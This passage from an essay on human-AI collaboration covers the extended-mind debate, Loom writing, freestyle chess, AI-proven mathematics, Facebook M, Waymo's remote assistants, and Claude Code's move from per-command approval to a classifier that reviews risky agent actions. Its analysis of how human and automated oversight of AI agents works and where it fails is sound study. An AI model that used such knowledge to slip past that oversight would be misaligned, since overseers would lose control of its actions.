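Philosophers had already asked when a tool becomes part of the person using it. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries, and he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argue that if Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, then Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, so some of his beliefs are outside his head.

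They don't extend this to every book or computer that somebody consults. Otto's notebook has four features that make it a clear case:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it might be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He accepts what he finds there automatically.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth criterion is necessary. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the argument, Clark uses only the first three and concludes that searching Google on a phone doesn't meet them, because people don't automatically believe what they find.

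A keen Loom user might meet the first two conditions but would probably fail the third, automatic acceptance, because using Loom means rejecting most of what the model writes. If the user began to accept every continuation, the model would come closer to being part of the user's mind by these standards, but the user would be steering less. Approval fatigue produces the same automatic acceptance in an accounts office. Otto can safely trust his notebook automatically because he chose the entries himself, so the fourth condition, past endorsement, matters more for a language model than for a notebook. The branches that a Loom user has read and kept meet this condition but a fresh continuation doesn't, so a saved tree is more like Otto's notebook than the model is.

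Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose a separate category for this kind of writing. They call it "midtended" because it falls between creation that a person directs from within and thinking that extends into outside objects. The term fits a Loom story well, since the writer approves each passage without having thought of it first.

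The best-known objection to the extended mind is that using a thing doesn't make it part of one's thinking. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa mock the idea by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and answering that it was coupled to the mathematician. They hold that what goes on inside an object matters, and nothing inside a pencil resembles thought. Clark grants that a notebook doesn't think on its own, but points out that a single neuron doesn't either. He claims that each can be part of a larger system that thinks.

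The riddle works less well for a language model, which does a great deal of processing itself. But that processing also makes the model look less like a part of the writer and more like a second contributor. Clark and Chalmers allow that even another person can be part of someone's mind. They suggest that a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals might hold some of the customer's beliefs, and perhaps even a desire.

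None of this settles who is in control. The philosopher Keith Butler objected that the brain always makes the final decision, so the notebook cannot be part of the mind. Clark answered that the same reasoning would exclude most of the brain, since stored memories don't make decisions either. This is a good defence of the extended mind, but it means that something can be part of a person without steering them. Suppose instead that Otto's notebook were an online service that listed each day's outings, and Otto always followed the list. He would consult it constantly, find it easy to use and trust it completely, so it would meet all three of Clark's conditions. But the company behind the service would be deciding where he went.

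An experiment could separate the two cases by changing one side's aims and watching how the other responds. If Otto comes to prefer parks to museums, an ordinary notebook gives him the addresses of any parks he has written down, while the online service might keep sending him to museums. For Loom, an experimenter could secretly swap the model for one that favours a certain airline. If the finished stories mention the airline no more often than before, the writer has corrected the slant. If they mention it constantly, whoever tuned the model is doing some of the steering, even though the writer still picked every branch.

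### The tree without the base model

Researchers worked on cyborgism in two AI safety training programmes in 2023, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS. Dupuis published another interface, Pantheon, with Sofia Vanhanen in 2024. The proposal has not grown into a large field. In mid-2026, LessWrong's *Cyborgism* topic page was still a stub listing a modest number of related posts.

AI companies have trained models to stay on task, keep track of long projects and act in the world, which Dupuis and janus advised against. The two expected companies to build agents unless people coordinated to prevent it, so this doesn't show that they were wrong about the danger. But better agents weaken their practical case, which relied on base models being more useful to a skilled person than agents that were still poor substitutes for people.

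Loom still works, and socketteer gives instructions for running it with an open model on the user's own computer. But a writer using Loom with an agent-trained model might not become a cyborg, because steering by selection requires continuations that differ, and tuning tends to make them alike. janus almost always used base models for this reason. If only one in 200 of a tuned model's continuations departs from its usual course, a batch of twenty will contain an alternative less than 10 per cent of the time. The writer would still choose every branch, but usually from versions of the same continuation.

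Such a model may also have learned to produce whatever earns a reward, like a high rating from its readers. Training would then have selected its continuations for their effects before the writer saw any of them. The arrangement that Dupuis and janus described therefore requires a base model as well as the tree.

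## Chess teams of people and computers: how long the person adds something

Since the 1990s, chess players have worked with computers much as a Loom user works with a language model, choosing among the options it suggests. Nobody can score a Loom story exactly, but every chess game has a result, so these players' tournaments provide some of the clearest evidence on how long a person can improve on a machine's choices.

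Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, proposed that people and machines play as partners. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he recalled wanting to create the highest level of chess ever played. In June 1998 he tried this "advanced chess" in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had a PC running a chess program of his choice.

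A month before their match with computers, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without them. The match with computers ended 3–3, and Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. He then won a five-minute playoff that was too fast for either man to use his laptop, according to a scornful column in The Independent. These are only a few games, but they suggest that computers gave more help to the player who was weaker at calculating tactics. They could not show whether a player with a program was stronger than the program itself, because no program played alone.

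### Two amateurs and three computers

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" chess tournament, in which entrants could use any hardware, any software and any number of people. At first the people seemed indispensable. Hydra, a specialised chess supercomputer, failed to reach the quarter-finals, and Kasparov wrote that it was no match for a strong player using a relatively weak laptop.

The winners, however, were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who played as "ZackS". ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their American ratings as 1685 and 1398, and notes that some of the grandmasters they faced were 1,000 points stronger. Under the Elo rating system, a player who is *d* points weaker should score 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points per game, or about one point in 317 games when the gap is 1,000 points. In the final,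 ZackS beat a team of a grandmaster, his strong colleague and their computers by 2.5 to 1.5.

In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), the winners described how they worked. They usually picked up to three possible moves, either from their own experience or because the programs agreed on them. Each partner explored different lines on different computers, then they compared the programs' evaluations of anything promising. They knew how each program tended to evaluate certain kinds of position, and they tried to look further ahead than the programs calculated.

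They drew three games of the final and won one, and the win depended heavily on preparation. Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of games against other people's programs. At move 16 the pair played an attacking pawn move that he had found in a correspondence game months before. By then they had gained two minutes on their clock, while their opponent was spending two or three minutes on each move. At move 23 nearly all their programs preferred a pawn move, but the pair moved the queen instead to disrupt their opponent's plans.

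Kasparov famously concluded from the tournament that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong human with a machine and a worse process. ZackS's account makes this plausible, but one team's win is weak evidence for a general rule, and ZackS came 54th out of 112 in the same series two years later.

### When the engines played alone

That later tournament, in June 2007, is the best available evidence of the person's declining contribution. Nickel (2007) reports in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that about half the entrants let their engines, the programs that calculate moves, play automatically. The others were "centaurs", people who chose moves with an engine's help. Five engines and five centaurs, none of them grandmasters, qualified for the final, so the two groups had about the same success rate.

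An engine called Mission control came first, with a performance rating (an estimate of a player's strength from a single event) of 2840. The five engines that qualified averaged 2716 and the five centaurs 2672, but two unusual entries account for that gap. Mission control ran on 32 processors, far more than most of its rivals, and one centaur had time to choose moves in only two of the eight games. Without these two, the engines averaged 2685 and the centaurs 2698. A 13-point difference over eight games each is far too small to show whether the people helped or did harm.

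People still added something in some settings. No engine playing alone had yet won a freestyle final, and many players wanted longer games because these might give humans a better chance. But Nickel, an experienced freestyle player, could not tell during his game against Mission control whether his opponent was an engine or a centaur (a person playing with an engine).

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also dates the turning point to about 2007. Gwern describes the human role as shrinking gradually. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later players, many of them weaker, mostly chose among the engine's suggestions. Eventually, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people contributed mainly by preparing openings.

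That preparation could matter a lot. In the previous final, Mission control came second to last, partly because it played a bad move from its opening book, a file of prepared moves that an engine follows without calculating. Its operator, Sujay Jagannathan, credited the later success to better book preparation, fewer bugs and some luck. Like the thermostat's designer, he did his part beforehand. He chose no moves during play, so the entry was not a hybrid while it ran.

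The organisers considered requiring entrants to make every move by hand, because automatic play had caused technical trouble. Each engine would then have had a human in the loop who contributed nothing to its choice of moves.

Correspondence chess gives people much more time, often days for a single move, and its international federation allows engines. Nearly all games between its leading players now end in draws. It is hard to judge from these results what the players add, because a draw can follow from a week of a person's analysis or from copying the engine's moves.

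### When corrections start to do harm

Kasparov thought that chess matches between people and computers were interesting only from about 1994 to 2004, because the computers were too weak before then and too strong afterwards. A person could still strengthen a team for some years after computers could beat people on their own, as the 2005 tournament showed. It is unclear whether other kinds of work will follow the same course.

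The broadest evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. It showed a loss on tasks that involved making a decision, such as classifying an image, and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text. Far fewer experiments tested creation tasks.

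Combinations of people and AI tended to gain when the people were better to begin with and to lose when the AI was. Chess fits this pattern only loosely, because Hydra was stronger than most of the people whose teams finished above it.

An example with invented figures shows how the same person can go from helping to harming. Suppose a person reviewing a machine's answers corrects 40 per cent of the wrong ones and spoils 5 per cent of the right ones. The table shows the results for 100 answers.

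| Right answers from the machine alone | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right answers from the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 12 | 3.5 | 78.5 |
| 90 | 4 | 4.5 | 89.5 |
| 98 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 93.9 |

Even though the person gets no worse at the job, they add less as the machine improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to turn into wrong ones. If the person corrects a share *c* of the errors and spoils a share *s* of the right answers, the team beats the machine only while the machine's accuracy is below *c* / (*c* + *s*), which is about 89 per cent here. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds a similar threshold for a different reason, which is that people tend to count shared evidence twice.

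The threshold can move, because someone who learns that the machine is usually right may interfere less, and someone with information the machine lacks may correct it more. Chess offers little scope for such corrections, since both players can see the whole board, the rules never change and everybody agrees on what counts as winning. A payment clerk can get new information by phoning a supplier, but freestyle chess players had no equivalent source. Chess is therefore a better guide to jobs in which the machine has all the relevant information than to jobs in which people keep supplying more.

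The experiments in the meta-analysis also predate the strongest current models. If the pattern it found still holds, better models should have made losses more common in decision tasks. Their effect is less clear in creative work, where a person can add an idea instead of only accepting or rejecting one.

### A proof that came before its explanation

Mathematical research is creative work of this kind, and how much people contribute to it now varies widely. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes some results that AI produced with minimal human intervention and others that came from long conversations with a mathematician. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google's Cogentic, a system of many AI agents, produced six papers to which people contributed nothing after the initial prompt.

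A week later, Google DeepMind published two more papers by Cogentic, this time with a human collaborator, the number theorist Carlo Pagano. The main one proves a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns number systems where a number can factor in more than one way. Among whole numbers, 6 breaks down into primes only as 2 × 3. If the system also includes the square root of −5, then 6 is also (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. The class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails.

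In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups behave on average. One prediction was that, across the number systems called imaginary quadratic fields, the class group has an average of exactly 2 elements whose fifth power is 1. Mathematicians had known the equivalent result for third powers since 1971, but for fifth powers they had not even proved that the average stays finite.

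Pagano's guidance did not consist of supplying the key idea. The fullest account is a Chinese news report, 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), which draws on a passage about human-AI collaboration in the main paper. The work went roughly as follows:

1. Cogentic greatly improved the best known bound, which had stood for 26 years, and then proved that the average is finite.
2. The research team urged it on towards the exact value, and it proved that the average is 2.
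3. Pagano studied the finished argument until he understood the idea behind it.
4. He turned that idea into a general method for any odd prime, not only five.
5. He gave the method back to the agents, which used it on other problems.

The last step produced a new proof of the 1971 result and the whole of the second paper. A second DeepMind agent, Aletheia2, used the same approach to improve a bound for the case of seven. It also helped digest Cogentic's long arguments and work out the general method, so the explanation was partly joint work too. Cogentic then wrote the main theorems of both papers in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and 新智元 reports that they all passed.

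Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) attributes both the first discovery and the later advances to the system, working under Pagano's guidance. Neither account describes him giving any mathematical hint before the first proof. His clearest contribution came after that proof, whereas chess players remained useful longest in preparing for a game.

It is harder to say whether Pagano made the system better at mathematics. Nobody ran the same agents without him, so it is unknown whether they would have found the general method alone, or how much longer they would have taken. Their six earlier papers suggest that they did not need a mathematician to prove new theorems. But while the agents did the proving, Pagano steered them by changing what they worked on next, based on where he thought his method would lead.

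### Beyond the score

When people suspected that ZackS had secret help, Kasparov, who had initiated this kind of chess, told ChessBase that it would not matter: "Only the moves they played count." Few other activities are judged only by their results. Mathematicians, for example, also care about which problems are worth solving and who answers for a mistake. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would give people no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, but lists choosing the problem and taking responsibility for the mathematics among the human contributions that deserve credit. A person can do both without making a proof more likely to succeed.

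A reviewer with the power to stop a machine can be worth having even when they make its decisions less accurate. Replacing a good chess move with a bad one may lose the game, but wrongly refusing a good payment in an accounts office usually only delays it. Suppose the machine is right 98 times in 100, as in the last row of the table, a bad payment costs £1,000, and a needless delay costs £10. On average, for every 100 payments, the reviewer holds up 4.9 good ones, which costs £49, and prevents 0.8 bad ones, which saves £800. The office gets fewer decisions right with the reviewer, but is £751 better off before paying the reviewer's wages.

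This reasoning justifies keeping a person only if that person can do the job. A person meant to stop bad payments has to recognise at least a few of them, and a person meant to take responsibility needs enough knowledge and authority to do so fairly. The freestyle organisers' proposed rule would have met neither condition, because it would have kept a person at every board only to move the pieces.

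## Facebook M and driverless taxis: people who fill the gaps

Many commercial AI systems can't finish their jobs alone, so companies hire people to do what the software cannot. The companies often train the software on these people's work, hoping to need fewer of them each year. Facebook tried this with an assistant called M and gave up after about two and a half years. Driverless taxi companies are trying it now and have got much further.

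### How M handled a request

Facebook began testing M, an assistant inside its Messenger app, in August 2015. Users typed what they wanted in ordinary language. David Marcus, who ran Messenger, announced M in a Facebook post, writing that, unlike its rivals, it could complete tasks for users, such as buying a gift and having it delivered, or booking a restaurant (Kokalitcheva, 2015, *Meet M, Facebook’s personal assistant that lives inside Messenger*).

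Software read each message first and tried to work out what the user wanted. When it failed, a person took over and replied as if the software were still answering, according to the design blog Big Medium, summarising an article by Tom Simonite in MIT Technology Review. Facebook called these contractors "M trainers". They made the bookings and purchases even when the software understood the request, as The Verge reported in *Facebook’s Siri-like personal assistant is called M, and it lives inside Messenger*. The trade site Social Media Today reports that contractors oversaw every request. The division of labour changed from one request to the next, so M had no single place on the ten-level scale of automation.

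Facebook wanted M's trainers to behave just as a computer would, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Meet M, Facebook’s new personal assistant*. This reverses Searle's Chinese room, where the man who writes the replies doesn't understand them. M's users could think they were writing to a program when a person who understood their messages was typing the replies.

M may have succeeded as a "stepping stone" on its first day, in the sense that the hybrid of software and human trainers chose its actions for their results. If a restaurant was full, a trainer could try another one or suggest a different evening. But most of that ability came from the trainers.

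Users could not have measured how much of the work the trainers did. The same problem arose with Nate, a shopping app that promised to use AI to complete purchases on any website. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors. They alleged that the app's real rate of automation was effectively zero and that workers in a Philippine call centre made the purchases by hand. Customers would have received the same parcel whether software or a person placed the order. The causal test for agents would not reveal the workers' role if the experimenter tested only the whole service, because the workers would adapt to a redesigned checkout page and the app would appear to have done so. To find out where the adaptation came from, the experimenter would have to test the app without the workers.

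### Why M stayed dependent on its staff

Facebook designed M to become more automated over time through machine learning, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook Launches M, Messengers Answer to Siri* (2015). Best Practice AI's *Facebook shuts down its virtual assistant chabot experiment* gives an estimate that M never passed 30 per cent automation. It also says 10,000 people had access to M, whereas Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook pulls the plug on its M digital Messenger assistant* (2018) says about 2,000 did. Both figures are a very small share of the 700 million people who used Messenger in 2015.

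M closed on 19 January 2018. Facebook told CNNMoney that it had launched the project "to learn what people needed and expected of an assistant" and was using what it had learned in other AI projects (*Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant*, 2018). If that was the purpose, M may have been a success, but it failed as a test of whether software can gradually take over from the people who fill its gaps.

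Best Practice AI blames the openness of the task. Users could ask M for anything, including a drawing or a better rate on a utility bill. The trainers handled unusual requests well, which gave users good reason to keep making them. As a result, the training data covered a huge variety of errands, with few examples of each.

The records may also have left out much of the work. Suppose a trainer phones a restaurant, learns that it has no table at 8:00, and persuades the manager to add one at 8:30. The chat would show only "Your table is booked for 8:30". A program trained on such chats could learn to write that sentence without learning how to get a table.

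Cost made both problems worse. The Christian Science Monitor noted that M's staff made it much more expensive than Siri, Apple's automated assistant, and that the costs could soar as more people used it. In a hypothetical case where each of Messenger's 700 million users made one request a month, software handled 30 per cent of the requests, and a trainer spent five minutes on each of the rest, Facebook would have needed about 255,000 full-time trainers. At 95 per cent automation, it would still have needed about 18,000. Facebook could avoid this cost by keeping M small, but a small service produces less data to learn from.

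Facebook did automate one part of M by narrowing the task to what its existing software could do. M Suggestions, which offered Messenger users prompts about payments, plans and stickers, ran without staff and continued after Facebook shut down the assistant.

One company's attempt with the methods of 2015 doesn't prove that the plan can never work. Facebook was right that software would eventually take over such errands, and AI agents now do many of those that M's trainers did. But these agents rely mainly on language models trained on vast amounts of text and then with rewards, and very little on records of assistants like M.

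### What happens when a car asks for help

A driverless taxi has a narrower job than M and can usually fail safely by stopping. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest such service in the United States. Its cars have nobody at the wheel, but they can send questions to staff in distant offices.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies to explain how they used such staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares those at the driverless truck company Aurora to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from beginning to end. Its remote assistants watch no car continuously and wait for one to send a request. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and Waymo's reply to Markey describe what happens next:

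1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as traffic cones in an unusual pattern, and sends a question: which lane do these cones close? It may do this even when it could confidently go on alone.
2. Waymo's system passes the question to a free assistant with a certificate for that kind of request.
3. The assistant looks at live video from the car's outside cameras, which they can rewind, and at a 3D picture of what the car has detected.
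4. The assistant answers the question, asks the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, proposes a path.
5. Meanwhile the car's software keeps control and keeps working on the problem. Waymo says that it resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant replies.
6. If an answer does arrive, the software checks it against the current surroundings and either uses or rejects it. The assistant goes back to waiting for the next request from any car.

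The whole exchange usually takes seconds. In one of Waymo's examples, a car on a narrow, blocked street needs to make room for a truck. Waymo's cars normally keep out of private driveways, but the assistant suggests using one. In another, the car waits before following a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. If the car can't continue even with advice, it stops, and Waymo may send someone to drive it away.

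The assistant is therefore only sometimes in the loop. The car may find its own way past the cones while the assistant is still studying the video, in which case it didn't need a person's help.

### Remote driving and the driver at the wheel

Remote assistance differs from remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes, and from supervision by a driver who sits in the car while the software drives.

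| Arrangement | Who has to notice a problem | Who controls the car | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | The car's software | The software | The car carries on by its own judgement or finds a place to stop |
| Remote driving | Usually the remote driver | The remote driver | The car has to stop |
| Supervising driver | The person in the seat | The software, until the person takes over | The car drives on, possibly into danger |

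Delay matters most in remote driving. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 miles an hour travels about four metres in that time. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American offices and 250 to those in the Philippines. Delay is less of a problem when a remote worker is only answering a question about traffic cones, because the car's software still does the braking.

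Companies differ on whether remote staff may drive the cars. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide use remote driving. In its answer to Markey, Tesla wrote that its staff may take direct control as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 miles an hour and never going above 10. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets a specially trained assistant prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February nobody had used it outside training.

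A supervising driver has the most power of the three and perhaps the hardest job. A question alerts a remote assistant that something needs attention, but the driver must notice the one dangerous moment in hours of uneventful travel. Bainbridge warned about this kind of monitoring in 1983. Companies still rely on such drivers where they trust the software least. In November 2026, after California barred its driverless cars from freeways, Waymo continued testing there with specialists at the wheel, according to Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*.

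### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the clearest figures on staffing. In February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. The cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week at that time, and more than half a million by November.

Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, needed far more people in 2023. The New York Times reported that it employed 1.5 operations workers per car and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. That staffing figure covered much more than remote assistance. Cruise said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the cars were receiving remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits.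 General Motors stopped funding the taxi service at the end of 2024.

Waymo's staffing figures are not enough to establish that its cars request help far less often than Cruise's did. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week, so there was an hour of staff time for every 340 miles. If each answer took 30 seconds and the assistants were never idle, they could have answered a question every 2.8 miles, which is within the range reported for Cruise. The true rate is probably much lower, since assistants need slack for busy periods and some deal with collisions instead, but only Waymo knows how much lower.

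Senator Markey asked how often the cars request human help, and all seven companies refused to say. Waymo told him that requests per mile had fallen materially but that the number was a trade secret. It also argued that the number reveals little about how well the cars drive, because they send requests even when they could proceed and resolve most of them on their own. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but a poor reason to withhold the more useful figure Markey also requested, which is how often a person's answer changes what the car does.

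Motional, another of the seven, reported a different statistic, the share of its remote sessions that concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share fell from about 90 per cent in 2022 to only about 6 per cent by 2026. Motional credits better software for changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. The figures fit that explanation, but Motional didn't disclose the total number of sessions. Suppose it once had 100 sessions in a given distance, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other ten stayed as common, the total has fallen to about 11. If other problems became more common as the cars attempted harder trips, the total may not have fallen at all.

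### How corrections become training data

Motional also told Markey that a car's request for help can make later requests unnecessary. The car sends a proposed plan, which a person approves or replaces. The reviewed plan and the car's sensor data can then become training data for the whole fleet.

This has an advantage over copying good drivers. Good drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to get back. A machine that copies the recordings may make one small error, end up in an unfamiliar situation and make a worse one. Suppose it gets one decision in 1,000 wrong in familiar situations, and a trip involves 100 decisions. If errors didn't affect later decisions, it would average 0.1 errors per trip. If each error made every later decision wrong too, the average would be about five.

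In 2011, the computer scientists Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". In outline, it works like this:

1. An expert drives, and the machine learns to copy the expert.
2. The machine drives and records the situations it gets into, including those that follow from its own mistakes.
3. The expert goes through these situations and marks what they would have done in each.
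4. A programmer adds the new examples to all the old ones and trains the machine again on the whole collection.
5. The process repeats from the second step.

Ross and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, errors with this method grow only in proportion to the length of the trip. They also tested the method on a racing game. After 15 rounds the machine no longer fell off the track, whereas a machine that learned only from the expert's laps hardly improved when given more laps.

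Remote assistance resembles DAgger because the examples come from trouble that the cars ran into. But DAgger's expert marks every situation in the record, whether or not the machine was in doubt, while a remote assistant sees only the situations in which a car requests help. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one detects no problem, so its most dangerous errors may never reach an assistant. Somebody has to find them by other means, such as a crash report or a complaint.

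The other obstacle is that each kind of odd situation is rare. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, and a car meets each one once in 100 million miles. A fleet that drives four million miles a week will meet about 40 odd situations every week, enough to keep people busy, but it will meet each kind only about twice a year. Engineers can add simulated examples, but only of situations that somebody has thought of, and a new city brings others. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expands to 15 American cities and beyond, its cars keep running into situations they have no script for.

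Even a known problem can continue after several attempts to fix it. In May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. Waymo paused its freeway rides and filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen such incursions, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing the traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. It cited "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective actions, as KQED reported in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

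Waymo called the episodes largely isolated. It also says that over more than 270 million miles its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers. Both that record and the regulator's complaint can be accurate, because a system can drive better than people on ordinary roads, where it has millions of examples, and still do badly in a construction zone whose layout changes overnight. The cars have got much further than M did, partly because roads vary less than errands, but the remaining cases are proving slow to automate for much the same reason as M's were.

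### A school bus in Austin

An incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026 suggests that when a driverless car calls a person, that person may not be in charge. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes what happened.

A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to wait. A Waymo car with no passengers, coming the other way, stopped and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed.

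The car had done the right thing until a person advised it, so this was a case of a human reviewer turning a right answer into a wrong one. About a month earlier, Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles, after federal regulators opened an inquiry into cars that passed school buses. Better software wouldn't necessarily prevent an error that comes from a person's advice.

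Every company had assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice, and in his report the senator reasonably treats the incident as a reason for doubt. The incident may have happened partly because the safeguard works better for some kinds of advice than others. A car can check a proposed path against its own sensors and refuse to drive into a cyclist. But when it requests help because its software is uncertain whether a bus's signals are active, it has little basis for rejecting the answer. Markey also asks whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence or saw outdated pictures. The assistant was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of foreign staff cannot explain the incident. The bus's signals were still active when the car moved off.

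In this exchange the assistant was a component of the system, because the software determined when to ask, what to ask and how to use the reply. Waymo measures its assistants by correctness and handling time, and withdraws their certification immediately for mistakes, as a manager might with a payment clerk. Software directs people more openly in Project Vend, an experiment with an AI shopkeeper, but the Austin assistant was also responding to a request from software.

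The assistant was an important component, since one word from them sent the car past the bus. But they were not steering, because a person who reports whether a bus's signals are active should give the same answer whatever the car will do next. An assistant who draws a path around a fallen tree would draw a different one if the tree lay elsewhere or the car were going somewhere else. That assistant steers for a few metres, though the car can reject the path. When a Tesla employee moves a stranded car by remote control, the roles are reversed, and the car's motor and wheels are components of the employee's plan.

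Waymo's remote assistants answer questions from the cars, but other people oversee the fleet. Waymo's auditors can look for patterns in the records of thousands of exchanges, and California's regulators can take the cars off the freeway. An assistant can do neither, and may never learn of a problem that no car reports. Sometimes a bystander has to deal with such a problem. Axios reported in *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) that a police officer got into a Waymo car and drove it out of the way during the confusion after a shooting.

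## Claude Code: from approving each command to automatic review

A coding agent sends its user questions, much as a Waymo car sends its remote assistants questions about the road. Many of the agent's questions are requests for permission. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is one of the most widely used coding agents. Since August 2026, a second AI model has by default answered most of its permission requests for the user. Anthropic made the change after collecting data on how users had been answering the requests.

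A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act on a computer. Anthropic's glossary calls this program the harness. The harness opens files and runs commands for the model, and stops for permission where the settings require it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop in which the model gathers context, acts and checks the result. When a test fails, the model reads the error and tries something else, so it chooses its actions for their effects.

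### Where the permission prompt sits

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks Claude Code to find out why some customers pay for delivery twice. In manual mode, which was the default until August, the work might go like this:

1. Claude, the model, reads the code that calculates the bill. This needs no permission.
2. It finds a line that adds the delivery charge a second time and proposes deleting it. A prompt appears, and the work waits for the owner's answer.
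3. It proposes a command that runs the shop's tests, and a second prompt appears.
4. One test fails, so it proposes another edit and then another test run, with a prompt for each.

The owner is in the loop at every prompt. Anthropic's documentation also describes a plan mode, in which Claude studies the code and writes a plan before editing anything. The owner can approve the plan and let Claude carry it out, approve it but check each edit, or choose "No, keep planning" and explain what should change.

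In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions that could do serious damage. The owner moves from "in the loop" to "on the loop", because work continues unless the owner interrupts it or the classifier blocks an action.

### What people do as they gain experience

Many users had already moved in this direction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

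Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people change how they oversee the agent, from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in.

That is plausible, but the figures allow other readings. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", and one turn in eleven is still not many. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Someone who approves every step can stop a bad one by refusing it, so a count of interruptions leaves out part of newcomers' oversight.

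Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), while only 11 per cent of stops were to get approval for an action. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). Claude itself classified these reasons, so the exact shares are uncertain, but most of the exchanges seem to have been about how to do the work, and few about whether a particular command was safe.

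### Ninety-seven per cent of prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figures behind the August decision. Users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented.

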